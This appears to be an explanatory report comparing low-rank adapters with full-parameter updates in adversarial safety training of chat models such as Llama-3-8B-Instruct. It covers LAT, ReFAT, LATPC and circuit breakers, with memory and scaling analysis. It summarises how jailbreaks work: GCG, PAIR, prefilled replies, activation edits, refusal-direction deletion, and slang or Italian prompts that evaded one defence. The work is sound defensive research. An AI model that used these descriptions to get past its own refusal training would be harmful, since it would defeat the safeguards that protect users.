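# Low-rank adapters versus full-parameter updates in adversarial safety training of language models

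## What is the difference between a low-rank and a full-parameter update?

Adversarial safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests even when someone is trying to make it comply. Developers can change the model's weights in two broad ways. A full-parameter update changes every weight directly, while a low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to some of them. Much of the published work on adversarial safety training uses adapters, which take fewer computing resources to train. Whether adapters also limit how robust the model can become depends on what changes they can make to the network.

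### Jailbreaks and adversarial training

In refusal training, developers collect examples or human ratings of safe and unsafe replies and train a chat model towards the safe ones. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a harmful answer from the model despite this training. People write some jailbreaks by hand and find others by automated search. Attackers who have the model's weights can also bypass the prompt and change the hidden activations, the vectors the model computes between input and output.

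The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) measured it on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They used a language-model classifier to judge the replies and checked its verdicts by hand. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, the ASR varied widely with the attack. It was 12.4% with no attack and 44.5% under GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a disruptive string of tokens. It rose to 84.9% when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's reply, and to 91.2% when the attacker changed the model's activations.

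Adversarial training brings the attack into the training loop. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers and later adapted it to language models. Its standard form is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(\theta;x,\delta,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a harmful request, y for the desired refusal and δ for an attack from a permitted set Δ. The loss 𝓛 is high when the model fails to refuse. The inner step searches for the attack that raises the loss most under the current weights, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce that loss. The formula doesn't cover attacks outside Δ. Zou and colleagues tested a Mistral-7B model that its developers had trained against GCG. Its attack success rate was 7.8% under GCG but 59.9% under PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt.

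The choice between adapters and full-parameter updates affects the outer step, because it determines which values of θ the training can reach. A full-parameter update can produce any set of weights that an adapter can, so its lowest possible training loss is never higher than an adapter's. This does not by itself show that full-parameter updates work better in practice, because training stops well short of the optimum, evaluators use attacks from outside Δ, and developers also want to preserve the model's usefulness on harmless requests.

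### The matrices that adapters modify

A transformer language model is a stack of layers, each of which revises a vector for every token of text. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report. Each layer has two main parts, an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between tokens and contains four weight matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections. The MLP block processes each token's vector separately and, in Llama models, contains three more matrices, called the gate, up and down projections.

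Developers usually choose from these seven matrices when adding adapters. The matrices they choose are called the target modules, and the layers in which they insert the adapters are called the adapters' placement. A full-parameter update also changes weights that adapters normally don't, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns the final vectors into predictions.

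### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each pretrained matrix and training a product of two thin matrices beside it. For a frozen matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}}$$

The rank r is normally far smaller than d_in or d_out. The constant α scales the added term. Training changes only A and B.

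A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the product BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. At the first step only B receives a nonzero gradient, because any change to A is still multiplied by zero. Once B is no longer zero, A receives a gradient too. After training, the developer can replace W with W', so the finished model runs at the same speed as one with a full-parameter update. Subtracting BA from W' recovers W.

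### What the rank limit rules out

It helps to write BA as a sum of r terms, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, does:

$$BA=\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Each term measures how strongly the input vector points along one direction, a_i, and adds a proportional amount of an output direction, b_i. With r = 16 and an input of 4,096 numbers, the adapted matrix gives exactly the same output as the original along at least 4,080 independent input directions. The change in the output also stays within a space of at most 16 dimensions. A full-parameter update has neither restriction.

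The rank of an update does not determine its size. Suppose a developer multiplies every entry of W by 1.01. The change is tiny, but if W has full rank, so does the update, and no low-rank adapter can reproduce it. Now suppose the developer wants the matrix to ignore one input direction. If u is a unit vector in that direction, the new matrix is W − Wuuᵀ, and the update has rank one. If the model relied heavily on that direction, its behaviour could change drastically. LoRA doesn't limit the size of the update, and training determines its directions.

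How much an adapter of a given rank loses depends on the ideal update for the task. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the best rank-r approximation to a matrix has an error equal to the matrix's (r + 1)th singular value. The singular values measure the matrix's strength along successive independent directions. An adapter therefore loses little if the ideal update concentrates its strength in a few directions, but a lot if the update spreads it evenly over thousands.

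The limit also applies to each of a network's matrices separately. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) analyzes a simplified network of L square linear layers, each with an adapter of rank R. Adaptation changes the product of the layers by a sum of L terms, one per adapter, each of rank at most R, so the total change can have rank up to RL. Under mild conditions on the weights, well-chosen adapters can match the best rank-RL approximation to any desired change in the overall map. With an adapter of rank 128 in each of 32 such layers, the total change can have rank up to 128 × 32 = 4,096, which equals the full width of Llama-3-8B.

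A real transformer is not a stack of linear layers, so this sum is an illustration and not a guarantee about Llama. For transformers, Zeng and Lee proved that adapters with a rank of half the embedding size are enough to turn one model into any other of the same size, again under mild conditions. For a width of 4,096 that means rank 2,048, far above the ranks of 16 or 128 in the examples below. But safety training doesn't have to reach an arbitrary target, because it starts from a model that already does most of what its developer wants. The proofs also show only that suitable adapters exist, not that gradient descent would find them.

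Even at maximum rank, an adapter is not quite equivalent to a full-parameter update, because learning through a product of two matrices differs from learning the matrix itself. Hu and colleagues claimed only that LoRA "roughly" recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning when the rank equals that of the pretrained matrices, every weight matrix has an adapter and the biases train too. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied poisoned training data rather than jailbreaks. They found that, in the theoretical limit of infinitely wide layers, full-rank LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the initial entries of A have a variance of 1/n, where n is the layer's input width. Standard software uses a third of that variance. In practice, Thinking Machines observed that large batches of training examples hurt LoRA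 more than full fine-tuning in some ordinary fine-tuning settings, and that a higher rank did not remove the penalty.

### Counting the trained parameters

An adapter on one matrix has r × d_in numbers in A and d_out × r in B, for a total of r(d_in + d_out). The table applies this formula to one layer of Llama-3-8B. The key and value projections are narrower than the others because the model's 32 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values.

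| Matrix | Input × output size | Weights in the matrix | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192r |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120r |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120r |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192r |
| Gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 18,432r |
| Up | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 18,432r |
| Down | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 18,432r |
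| **One layer** | | **218.1 million** | **81,920r** |

Rank-128 adapters on all seven matrices in all 32 layers have 81,920 × 128 × 32 ≈ 336 million parameters, or 4.8% of the 6.98 billion weights in the matrices themselves. Rank-16 adapters in layers 0 to 20, the layers that Zou and colleagues adapted, have 81,920 × 16 × 21 ≈ 27.5 million parameters, or 0.39% of the same 6.98 billion. The first configuration therefore trains about twelve times as many parameters as the second. In both, two thirds of the parameters are in the MLP adapters.

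Published counts can differ slightly from this formula's results. The formula gives 0.67 billion parameters for rank-256 adapters on all of Llama-3.1-8B, a later model with the same layer shapes, but Thinking Machines gave 0.70 billion. An extra adapter on the final prediction matrix would account for the difference.

### Memory during training

A low-rank update saves a lot of memory, but the saving is much smaller than the reduction in trained parameters because the frozen weights must still be held on the graphics card. The exact figures depend on the optimiser and numerical precision. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual accounting for Adam, the most common optimiser, with mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Each trained parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running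 averages. The total is 16 bytes, compared with 2 for a frozen weight in 16-bit precision. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte convention.

Llama-3-8B has about 8.03 billion weights in total. This figure adds roughly 1.05 billion for the token table and the prediction matrix, based on the vocabulary of 128,256 tokens that *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists for Llama-3.1-8B. Under the assumptions above, the requirements are:

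| Update | Frozen weights | Trained parameters, gradients and optimiser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | none | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Adapters, rank 128, all 32 layers | 16.1 GB | 5.4 GB | 21.4 GB |
| Adapters, rank 16, layers 0 to 20 | 16.1 GB | 0.4 GB | 16.5 GB |

The gap is smaller if the developer keeps everything in 16-bit precision. Each trained parameter then takes 8 bytes, and the full-parameter update needs about 64 GB, compared with 18.7 GB for the rank-128 adapters. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Their full-parameter baseline works out to about 7 bytes per weight, well under the 16-byte convention.

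These totals exclude activations, which training must hold in memory under either kind of update. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations take about 60 GB for a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on batches of 32 texts of a thousand tokens each, or about 8 GB if the software recomputes most of them when needed.

The difference in memory use determines what hardware a laboratory needs. Zou and colleagues trained their adapters in 20 minutes on one 80 GB GPU. A full-parameter update at 16 bytes per weight would not fit on that GPU. However, they gave greater stability and better retention of the model's ordinary abilities as their reasons for choosing LoRA, not memory savings.

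LoRA reduces computation by less than it reduces memory. Thinking Machines calculated that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning per training pass, because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights. In adversarial training, this reduction applies only to the outer step, which updates the weights. The inner search needs gradients with respect to the attack, not the weights, so it takes about the same amount of computation with either method.

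### Separating the choices

A developer who uses adapters must choose a rank, a set of target modules and a placement. Each of these can affect robustness, and each is separate from the choice between an adapter and a full-parameter update. Only the rank is specific to adapters, since a developer can also restrict direct training to certain matrices or layers. For example, one baseline that Hu and colleagues cited trained only the last two layers of a model, with no rank limit.

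If a model with rank-16 adapters in layers 0 to 20 is easier to jailbreak than one with a full-parameter update, the cause could be the rank, the eleven untouched layers, the frozen token table, or the fact that training two matrices proceeds differently from training the full weights. Comparisons between adapters can also vary more than one thing at once, since MLP adapters have about twice as many parameters as attention adapters of the same rank. Thinking Machines therefore compared attention adapters at rank 256 with MLP adapters at rank 128, which have nearly the same number of parameters.

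## How do the main training methods work, and which weights do they change?

The min-max problem doesn't specify what an attack may change, how training searches for the attack, or what the model should learn in response. Latent adversarial training (LAT), embedding-space adversarial training and refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) differ on these points, but all teach the model to refuse while an attack alters its internal vectors. Representation rerouting (RR), the main version of circuit breakers, trains without an attack and changes the activations that harmful text produces. None of these methods mathematically requires an adapter, but researchers have often used one. The adapters' ranks, target modules and placements vary widely, and papers don't always report them.

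### Targeted latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden activations instead of its prompt. Earlier versions used an untargeted attack, which pushes the model away from the desired reply but not towards any particular alternative. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues introduced a targeted attack, which pushes the model towards a specific harmful reply. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them. Models represent concepts more abstractly in their activations than in their input, so the researchers hoped that attacking the activations would help training remove the circuitry behind the harmful behaviour. They judged that their results supported but did not confirm this hypothesis.

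For jailbreak robustness, each training example contains a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful reply r. The researchers generated the requests with Mistral-7B, the refusals with Llama-2-7B-chat and the harmful replies with Zephyr-7B-Beta (a helpful variant of Mistral-7B). They also used UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's usefulness.

A training step begins with the inner attack. The attack adds vectors to the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and revises. It does this at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and only at the tokens of the request. The reply's tokens stay as they are, because the attack and the defence use different replies to the same request. With δ standing for all the added vectors, the attack minimises

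$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta)=-\log P_\theta(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\bigl(1-P_\theta(c\mid x,\delta)\bigr)$$

The loss falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely and the refusal less likely.

The search runs several steps of projected gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, moves δ a short way against the gradient, and shrinks any perturbation whose L2 norm (its ordinary length) exceeds a limit ε back to that length. The search optimises the perturbations at all four layers together, but the limit applies to each layer separately.

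The bound ε affects what the model can learn. An attack with no limit could overwrite the request's activations entirely and leave the model with nothing to base a refusal on. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they used LAT to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. When ε was too large in an early layer, the attack stopped the model from forgetting. They chose ε by trying a range of values, but they don't give the final value for the jailbreak experiments or the number of gradient steps. They also found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spread roughly evenly through the network.

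The outer step holds δ fixed and changes the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}}(\theta)=-\log P_\theta(c\mid x,\delta)-\log\bigl(1-P_\theta(r\mid x,\delta)\bigr)$$

This is the attack's loss with the two replies swapped. The inner and outer steps therefore have opposing objectives, but unlike in the standard min-max problem, they don't optimise exactly the same quantity.

A model that trained only on this loss could learn to refuse everything. To prevent that, the outer step adds a second term, which it computes on harmless conversations with no attack present. In the Llama-2 experiments this term was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, −log P(y | x), where y is the reply in the dataset. In the Llama-3 experiments it was a KL divergence:

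$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl[P_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr]$$

Here θ* stands for the original weights. The divergence is zero when the trained model gives every next token the same probability as the original model did, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL version generally preserved abilities better. They suggested that supervised fine-tuning can lower a capable model's performance towards the quality of its training data, while the KL term only keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

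To test whether the target mattered, they also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an untargeted attack, which only tried to stop the model from refusing. The resulting model kept more of its general ability than the targeted version. It was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, but much weaker against GCG and against attackers who wrote the opening of its reply.

The model that Sheshadri and colleagues presented as their jailbreak result combined refusal training with attacks on both the input embeddings and the residual stream, so its robustness can't be attributed to LAT alone.

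They also don't state which weights they trained in these experiments. To make models forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, they used rank-64 adapters with one method and trained the MLP weights in three layers directly, at full rank, with another. In a third experiment, on forgetting the Harry Potter books, they put rank-64 adapters on all linear matrices but also changed the shape of the attack. None of these experiments isolates the effect of using adapters instead of full-rank updates.

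The hardware suggests that the jailbreak runs used adapters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each LAT model on a single A100 or H100 graphics card, which typically holds up to 80 GB. A full-parameter update of Llama-3-8B takes about 64 GB even with everything in 16-bit precision, and a frozen copy of the original model for the KL term takes another 16 GB, which would leave no room for activations. Adapters are the simplest explanation, although a more memory-efficient optimiser or moving some data off the card would also have made the training fit.

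### Attacks on the input embeddings

Embedding-space adversarial training perturbs the embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first layer. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues proposed it in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). The inner attack adds vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request, using gradient descent to find the ones that make a harmful reply most likely. The outer step, as in LAT, makes a safe reply more likely and a harmful one less likely.

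The perturbed embeddings don't have to match any real token, so the search takes much less computation than GCG, which has to choose among actual tokens and tests many candidates at each step. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compared how many passes through the model each method needs for every pass in plain refusal training. Embedding-space training and LAT each needed 11 forward and 11 backward passes. R2D2, which trains against GCG, needed 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes.

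The attack changes the embeddings of a single request, not the model's token embedding table, so it works the same way whether training updates that table or freezes it, as adapter training normally does.

### Refusal feature adversarial training

ReFAT removes the inner search altogether. Yu and colleagues built it on an earlier finding that chat models rely heavily on a single direction in their activations when they decide whether to refuse. They estimated this direction, the refusal feature, by averaging the activations at the last token of harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless requests:

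$$r^{(\ell)}=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}}h^{(\ell)}(x)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}}h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

The attack then deletes whatever part of a harmful request's activation lies along that direction. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the perturbed activation is

$$h'=h-\hat r\hat r^{\top}h$$

This is a rank-one operation, like the earlier example of a matrix that ignores one input direction, but it applies to the activations and only during training.

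Yu and colleagues gave two kinds of evidence that the deletion resembles real jailbreaks. They first measured how successful attacks of four types changed the activations of three models. The changes aligned with the direction opposite the refusal feature far more closely than chance would predict. They then reset the activation along the refusal feature to its usual value for harmful requests, and the attacks largely stopped working. The second test is stronger evidence because it shows that the attacks depended on the change.

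Their evidence that the deletion is close to the worst possible perturbation is weaker. They compared the refusal feature with 99 random directions of equal length and found that refusal features from the last few layers did nearly the most damage. A gradient search could still find a more damaging perturbation than any of the random directions.

The model trains on batches of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful replies. In a randomly chosen half of the passes on harmful requests, the software removes the refusal feature from the last three quarters of the layers (layers 8 to 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct), so the model learns to refuse with or without it. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the desired reply for both kinds of request. Because the activations shift as the weights change, the software re-estimates the refusal feature every four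 steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Re-estimating it adds about 50% more forward passes but no backward passes.

Yu and colleagues trained adapters on all linear matrices, with rank 128 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B and rank 64 for Gemma-7B. They don't explain the difference in rank. One pass through the data gave the best robustness, and further training led to overfitting and a higher attack success rate. Some GCG prompts still worked on the trained Llama model by making it switch to Italian or heavy slang, which were unlike the instructions used to define the refusal feature.

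In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called LATPC. They argued that some coordinates of the activation vector matter more for refusal than others. For each coordinate, they measured how much the difference between harmful and harmless requests varied across pairs, then kept the 30% with the least variation. The attack subtracts 0.6 times the average difference in those coordinates only. The outer loss again combines the log-likelihood of refusals under attack with the log-likelihood of ordinary replies.

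LATPC also has a component that operates after training to reduce unnecessary refusals. A linear classifier at each layer looks for harmless requests that appear dangerous, and the software shifts their activations towards those of plainly harmless requests. This changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, so LATPC's results don't reflect the adapters alone.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yi and colleagues put rank-64 adapters only in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and they attributed this choice to the targeted LAT configuration. In Sheshadri and colleagues' paper, however, those are the layers that the attack perturbs, and the paper does not limit the trained weights to them. A method can perturb the activations in some layers while training the weights in others.

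### Representation rerouting

RR is based on Zou and colleagues' reasoning that a model must pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, whatever the prompt. RR disrupts those states during training, so that an attacker who gets past the model's refusal should still get nothing useful. Training therefore requires examples of harmful text but no simulated attacks.

The method compares the trained model with the original at chosen loss layers. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and h_θ(x) the trained model's activations on the same text. For harmful text x_s, the loss is

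$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{h_0(x_s)\cdot h_\theta(x_s)}{\lVert h_0(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h_\theta(x_s)\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the loss is zero once the vectors are at right angles, and training doesn't push them further toward opposite directions. The loss doesn't specify which of the thousands of perpendicular directions the new activations should take.

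For harmless text x_r from the retain set, the loss is the L2 distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\lVert h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2$$

This term penalises any change, whether in direction or in length.

The total loss weights the two terms according to a schedule. At step t of T, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\gamma\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s+\gamma\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

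Zou and colleagues write the constant γ as α, which is unrelated to the α that scales a LoRA update. They set it to 10 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5 for Mistral-7B, and trained for 150 steps at a batch size of 16. For Llama, the weight on the rerouting loss therefore falls from about 10 to 5, while the weight on the retain loss rises from almost zero to 5, so the two are equal only at the final step. Even then, the losses may still differ in influence, because the rerouting loss is based on a cosine and can't exceed 1, while the retain loss is a distance with no upper limit.

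At the start of training, the trained model is identical to the original, so the cosine is exactly 1, its maximum. A smooth function has zero slope at its maximum, so in exact arithmetic the rerouting loss gives no gradient. Rounding errors presumably produce the first nonzero gradient. This applies to both adapters and full-parameter updates, since both begin from the original model.

The choice of text matters as much as the loss. A well-trained chat model refuses most harmful requests, so its activations on them often represent a refusal, which training should preserve. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful replies with the requests removed, so that the model would process the harmful text itself. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set. Without these refusals, the average ASR was even lower,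 at 0.6%, but the model lost some general ability.

Two alternatives to the cosine loss worked less well. One pushed the harmful activations towards a fixed random direction, as an earlier method for removing knowledge had done, and failed to converge on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The other used a new random direction with positive entries at each step. It converged, but left an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

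For the language models, Zou and colleagues computed the loss on activations at layers 10 and 20, and put adapters in every linear matrix from layer 0 to layer 20. Adapters above layer 20 would have received no gradient, because they cannot affect the activations at layer 20 or below. For a model that also accepts images, they computed the loss only at layer 16 and put adapters only in layers 14 to 16.

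The trained Llama model behaved as expected from the losses. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful reply, its activations at layer 5 stayed close to the original model's, but those from layer 10 onwards pointed in a sharply different direction. The activations often grew much larger in norm, although neither loss directly rewards this on harmful text. In some attacks, the model began a harmful answer and then drifted into meaningless text.

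### Where the original activations come from

Both terms of the RR loss require h₀(x), the original model's activations, for every text in every batch. With an adapter, the original weights are still in memory, so the software can compute h₀(x) exactly with one extra forward pass and no extra copy of the weights. For this pass, it skips the product BA in every adapted matrix and doesn't compute gradients. It then switches the adapters on, runs the text again and computes the loss.

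A full-parameter update overwrites the original weights at its first step, so the developer has to store the reference separately. A frozen copy of Llama-3-8B takes 16.1 GB in 16-bit precision, on top of the 128 GB that the full-parameter update needs. The loss uses nothing above layer 20, so the developer could drop the later layers from the copy and reduce it to about 10 GB.

The other option is to run the original model over the training texts before training and save its activations at the loss layers. With two loss layers and 4,096 numbers in each, a token takes about 16 kilobytes in 16-bit precision. A set of 2,400 texts with 512 tokens each would take about 20 GB, which fits on a disk. This avoids keeping a second copy of the model and repeating its forward passes, but the developer must choose all the texts before training starts.

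All of these arrangements give the same h₀(x), apart from rounding, and therefore the same loss. Adapters are more convenient for RR because it needs a reference, but that need doesn't make them more effective. Zou and colleagues say they used LoRA for stability and better retention, which concern the update itself rather than how h₀(x) is obtained.

LAT with the KL term similarly needs the original model's next-token probabilities, which for Llama-3-8B means 128,256 numbers per token of text. Saving them in advance would take about sixteen times as much space as saving the RR activations, so keeping a second copy of the model is more practical for a full-parameter update. ReFAT, LATPC and the supervised version of LAT don't compare the model with its original state, so a developer could switch them to full-parameter updates without this extra memory or storage.

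### Published settings

The table gives the settings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct unless it names another model. "Not stated" means that the paper doesn't give the setting for its jailbreak experiments.

| Setting | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | LATPC | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Sheshadri and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Yi and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
| LoRA rank | Not stated | 128 (64 for Gemma-7B) | 64 | Not stated; later papers give 16 |
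| LoRA α | Not stated | 32 | 128 | Not stated |
| Target modules | Not stated | All linear matrices | Not stated | All linear matrices |
| Adapted layers | Not stated | All, by implication | 8, 16, 24, 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Perturbed layers | 8, 16, 24, 30, plus the input embeddings | 8 to 32 | Not stated separately from the adapted layers | None |
| Loss layers | None; loss on the output | None; loss on the output | None; loss on the output | 10 and 20 |
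| Harmful data | Generated requests, each with a refusal and a harmful reply | 5,000 requests with refusals | 5,000 requests with refusals | Generated harmful requests and replies |
| Harmless data | UltraChat | 5,000 UltraChat requests and 150 from XSTest | 5,000 UltraChat requests and 128 from OR-Bench | UltraChat, XSTest and extra refusals |
| Training length | Not stated | One pass through the data, batch size 32 | Not stated; effective batch size 32 | 150 steps, batch size 16 |

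XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of requests that test for unnecessary refusals. One pass through ReFAT's 10,150 examples takes about 317 steps if each batch contains 32 examples in total.

These settings differ greatly in how many parameters they train. ReFAT's adapters on Llama-3-8B-Instruct have about 336 million parameters, and RR's have 27.5 million if the rank was 16. LATPC's attack and loss are very similar to ReFAT's, but its adapters would have about 21 million parameters, a sixteenth of ReFAT's total, if they cover all seven matrices in each of the four layers.

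The scaling factor α/r also differs, at 0.25 for ReFAT and 2 for LATPC on the same model. Both used a learning rate of 0.00002, but the same values in B and A would change the model's weights eight times as much in LATPC.

### What the original tests found

The 2024 papers reported large gains. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no attack and under nine attacks, and found that RR lowered the average ASR from 38.1% to 3.8%. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Training included none of these attacks. The Llama model's ASR fell from 84.9% to 3.3% when the attacker wrote the opening of the reply, and from 91.2% to 8.7% when the attacker changed its activations. General ability fell only slightly, and the share of 500 harmless requests from real users that the Llama model refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

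Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training, embedding attacks and latent adversarial training (LAT), and reported low attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the attacker wrote the opening of the reply, the rate fell from 48.8% to 13.5% with refusal training alone and to 6.8% with the full method. Against GCG, it fell from 19.7% to 3.9% with refusal training alone and to 0.9% with the full method. The benefit of the adversarial part was clearer against PAIR, where the rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with the full method.

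On Llama-2-7B-chat, the full method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

The next table shows these results alongside those for ReFAT and LATPC. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | ASR under PAIR | ASR under GCG | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
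| RR | 18.7 → 7.5 | 44.5 → 2.5 | 65.6 → 65.0 |
| LAT with embedding attacks | 8.9 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 0.9 | 63.8 → 61.3 |
| ReFAT | 29.9 → 11.5 | 27.1 → 13.3 | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| LATPC, with its calibration | 62.4 → 17.0 | 20.8 → 0.6 | 62.6 → 63.1 |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the papers used different requests, versions of the attack and judges. Even before training, the same model's ASR under PAIR ranges from 8.9% to 62.4%. The choice of judge alone can account for a large gap. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the untrained model's ASR under PAIR at 8.9% with one automated judge and 54.0% with another.

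Later tests cast doubt on the early results. Yu and colleagues deleted the refusal feature from the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The ASR was 45.0%, not far below the untrained model's 53.3%, compared with 10.4% for their own ReFAT model. This attack favours ReFAT because that model was trained against almost exactly the same perturbation.

Yi and colleagues used an adaptive attack that combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against targeted LAT and 65% against ReFAT, compared with 76% against the model without either method. The results differed more on HarmBench, where the same attack succeeded 12.9% of the time against targeted LAT and 88.1% against ReFAT. Yi and colleagues gave no success rate for circuit breakers, because the model so often answered jailbreak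 prompts with repetitive or meaningless text. Zou and colleagues limited their claims for RR to single-turn conversations.

On Llama, LATPC's attack success rate under the adaptive attack on HarmBench was 13.8%, far below ReFAT's and slightly above targeted LAT's. The low rate came mostly from the calibration that operates after training. Without it, the same trained model's rate was 67.9%. On Mistral-7B, however, the calibration raised the rate from 10.7% to 26.4%.

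## What must a fair comparison hold fixed?

None of the original tests of these methods isolated the effect of rank. Isolating it requires a comparison in which only the form of the update differs and the researcher tunes each form separately. Without separate tuning, a setting that suits one rank can make another perform worse, and the difference then looks like an effect of rank.

### The scaling factor

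LoRA multiplies the product BA by α/r, so raising the rank from 8 to 256 while leaving α at 16 cuts this factor from 2 to 0.0625. The larger adapter can change the weights in more directions, but the factor applied to each is 1/32 as large.

*A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023) argues that LoRA's scaling factor, α/r, shrinks too fast as the rank r rises. The paper proves that at very high ranks learning becomes unstable or collapses unless the factor is proportional to 1/√r. Kalajdzievski then trained Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048. With α/r, every rank ended at about the same loss, and the gradients shrank as the rank rose. With α/√r, higher ranks reached lower losses, so someone who saw only the α/r runs would have wrongly concluded that rank makes no difference.

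All these runs used a learning rate of 0.00005. Kalajdzievski tried other rates only with α/r at rank 4, and none matched the high-rank α/√r runs. This suggests that rank 4 was too small for the task but leaves open whether α/r would have worked at high rank with a higher learning rate.

Thinking Machines ran that test with the usual factor α/r, setting α = 32 and searching for the best learning rate at each rank from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning, and the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Dividing by r doesn't stop high ranks from learning if the learning rate is high enough.

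A short calculation explains most of the disagreement. Let s be the scaling factor and η the learning rate. Adam takes steps of roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's size, so at the first step each entry of B moves by about η. All r terms of BA push the output in the direction that lowers the loss, so the output moves in proportion to ηsr, and the rank cancels if s = α/r. In plain gradient descent, the step in B is also proportional to s, so the output moves in proportion to ηs²r, and the rank cancels if s = α/√r. Kalajdzievski's main runs used a version of Adam, so the α/√r adapters also took larger effective steps at higher ranks.

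Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, extended this analysis to later steps, using a simplified form of Adam. For the standard initialisation, they derived these rules:

| Scaling factor | Best learning rate as rank rises | Rate at rank 256 relative to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| α/r | Constant | 1 |
| α/√r | Falls as r^(−1/4) | 1/4 |
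| Constant | Falls as r^(−1/2) | 1/16 |

The experiments on language and image models broadly supported the first and last rows. The theory assumes large ranks, so it is least reliable at low ranks.

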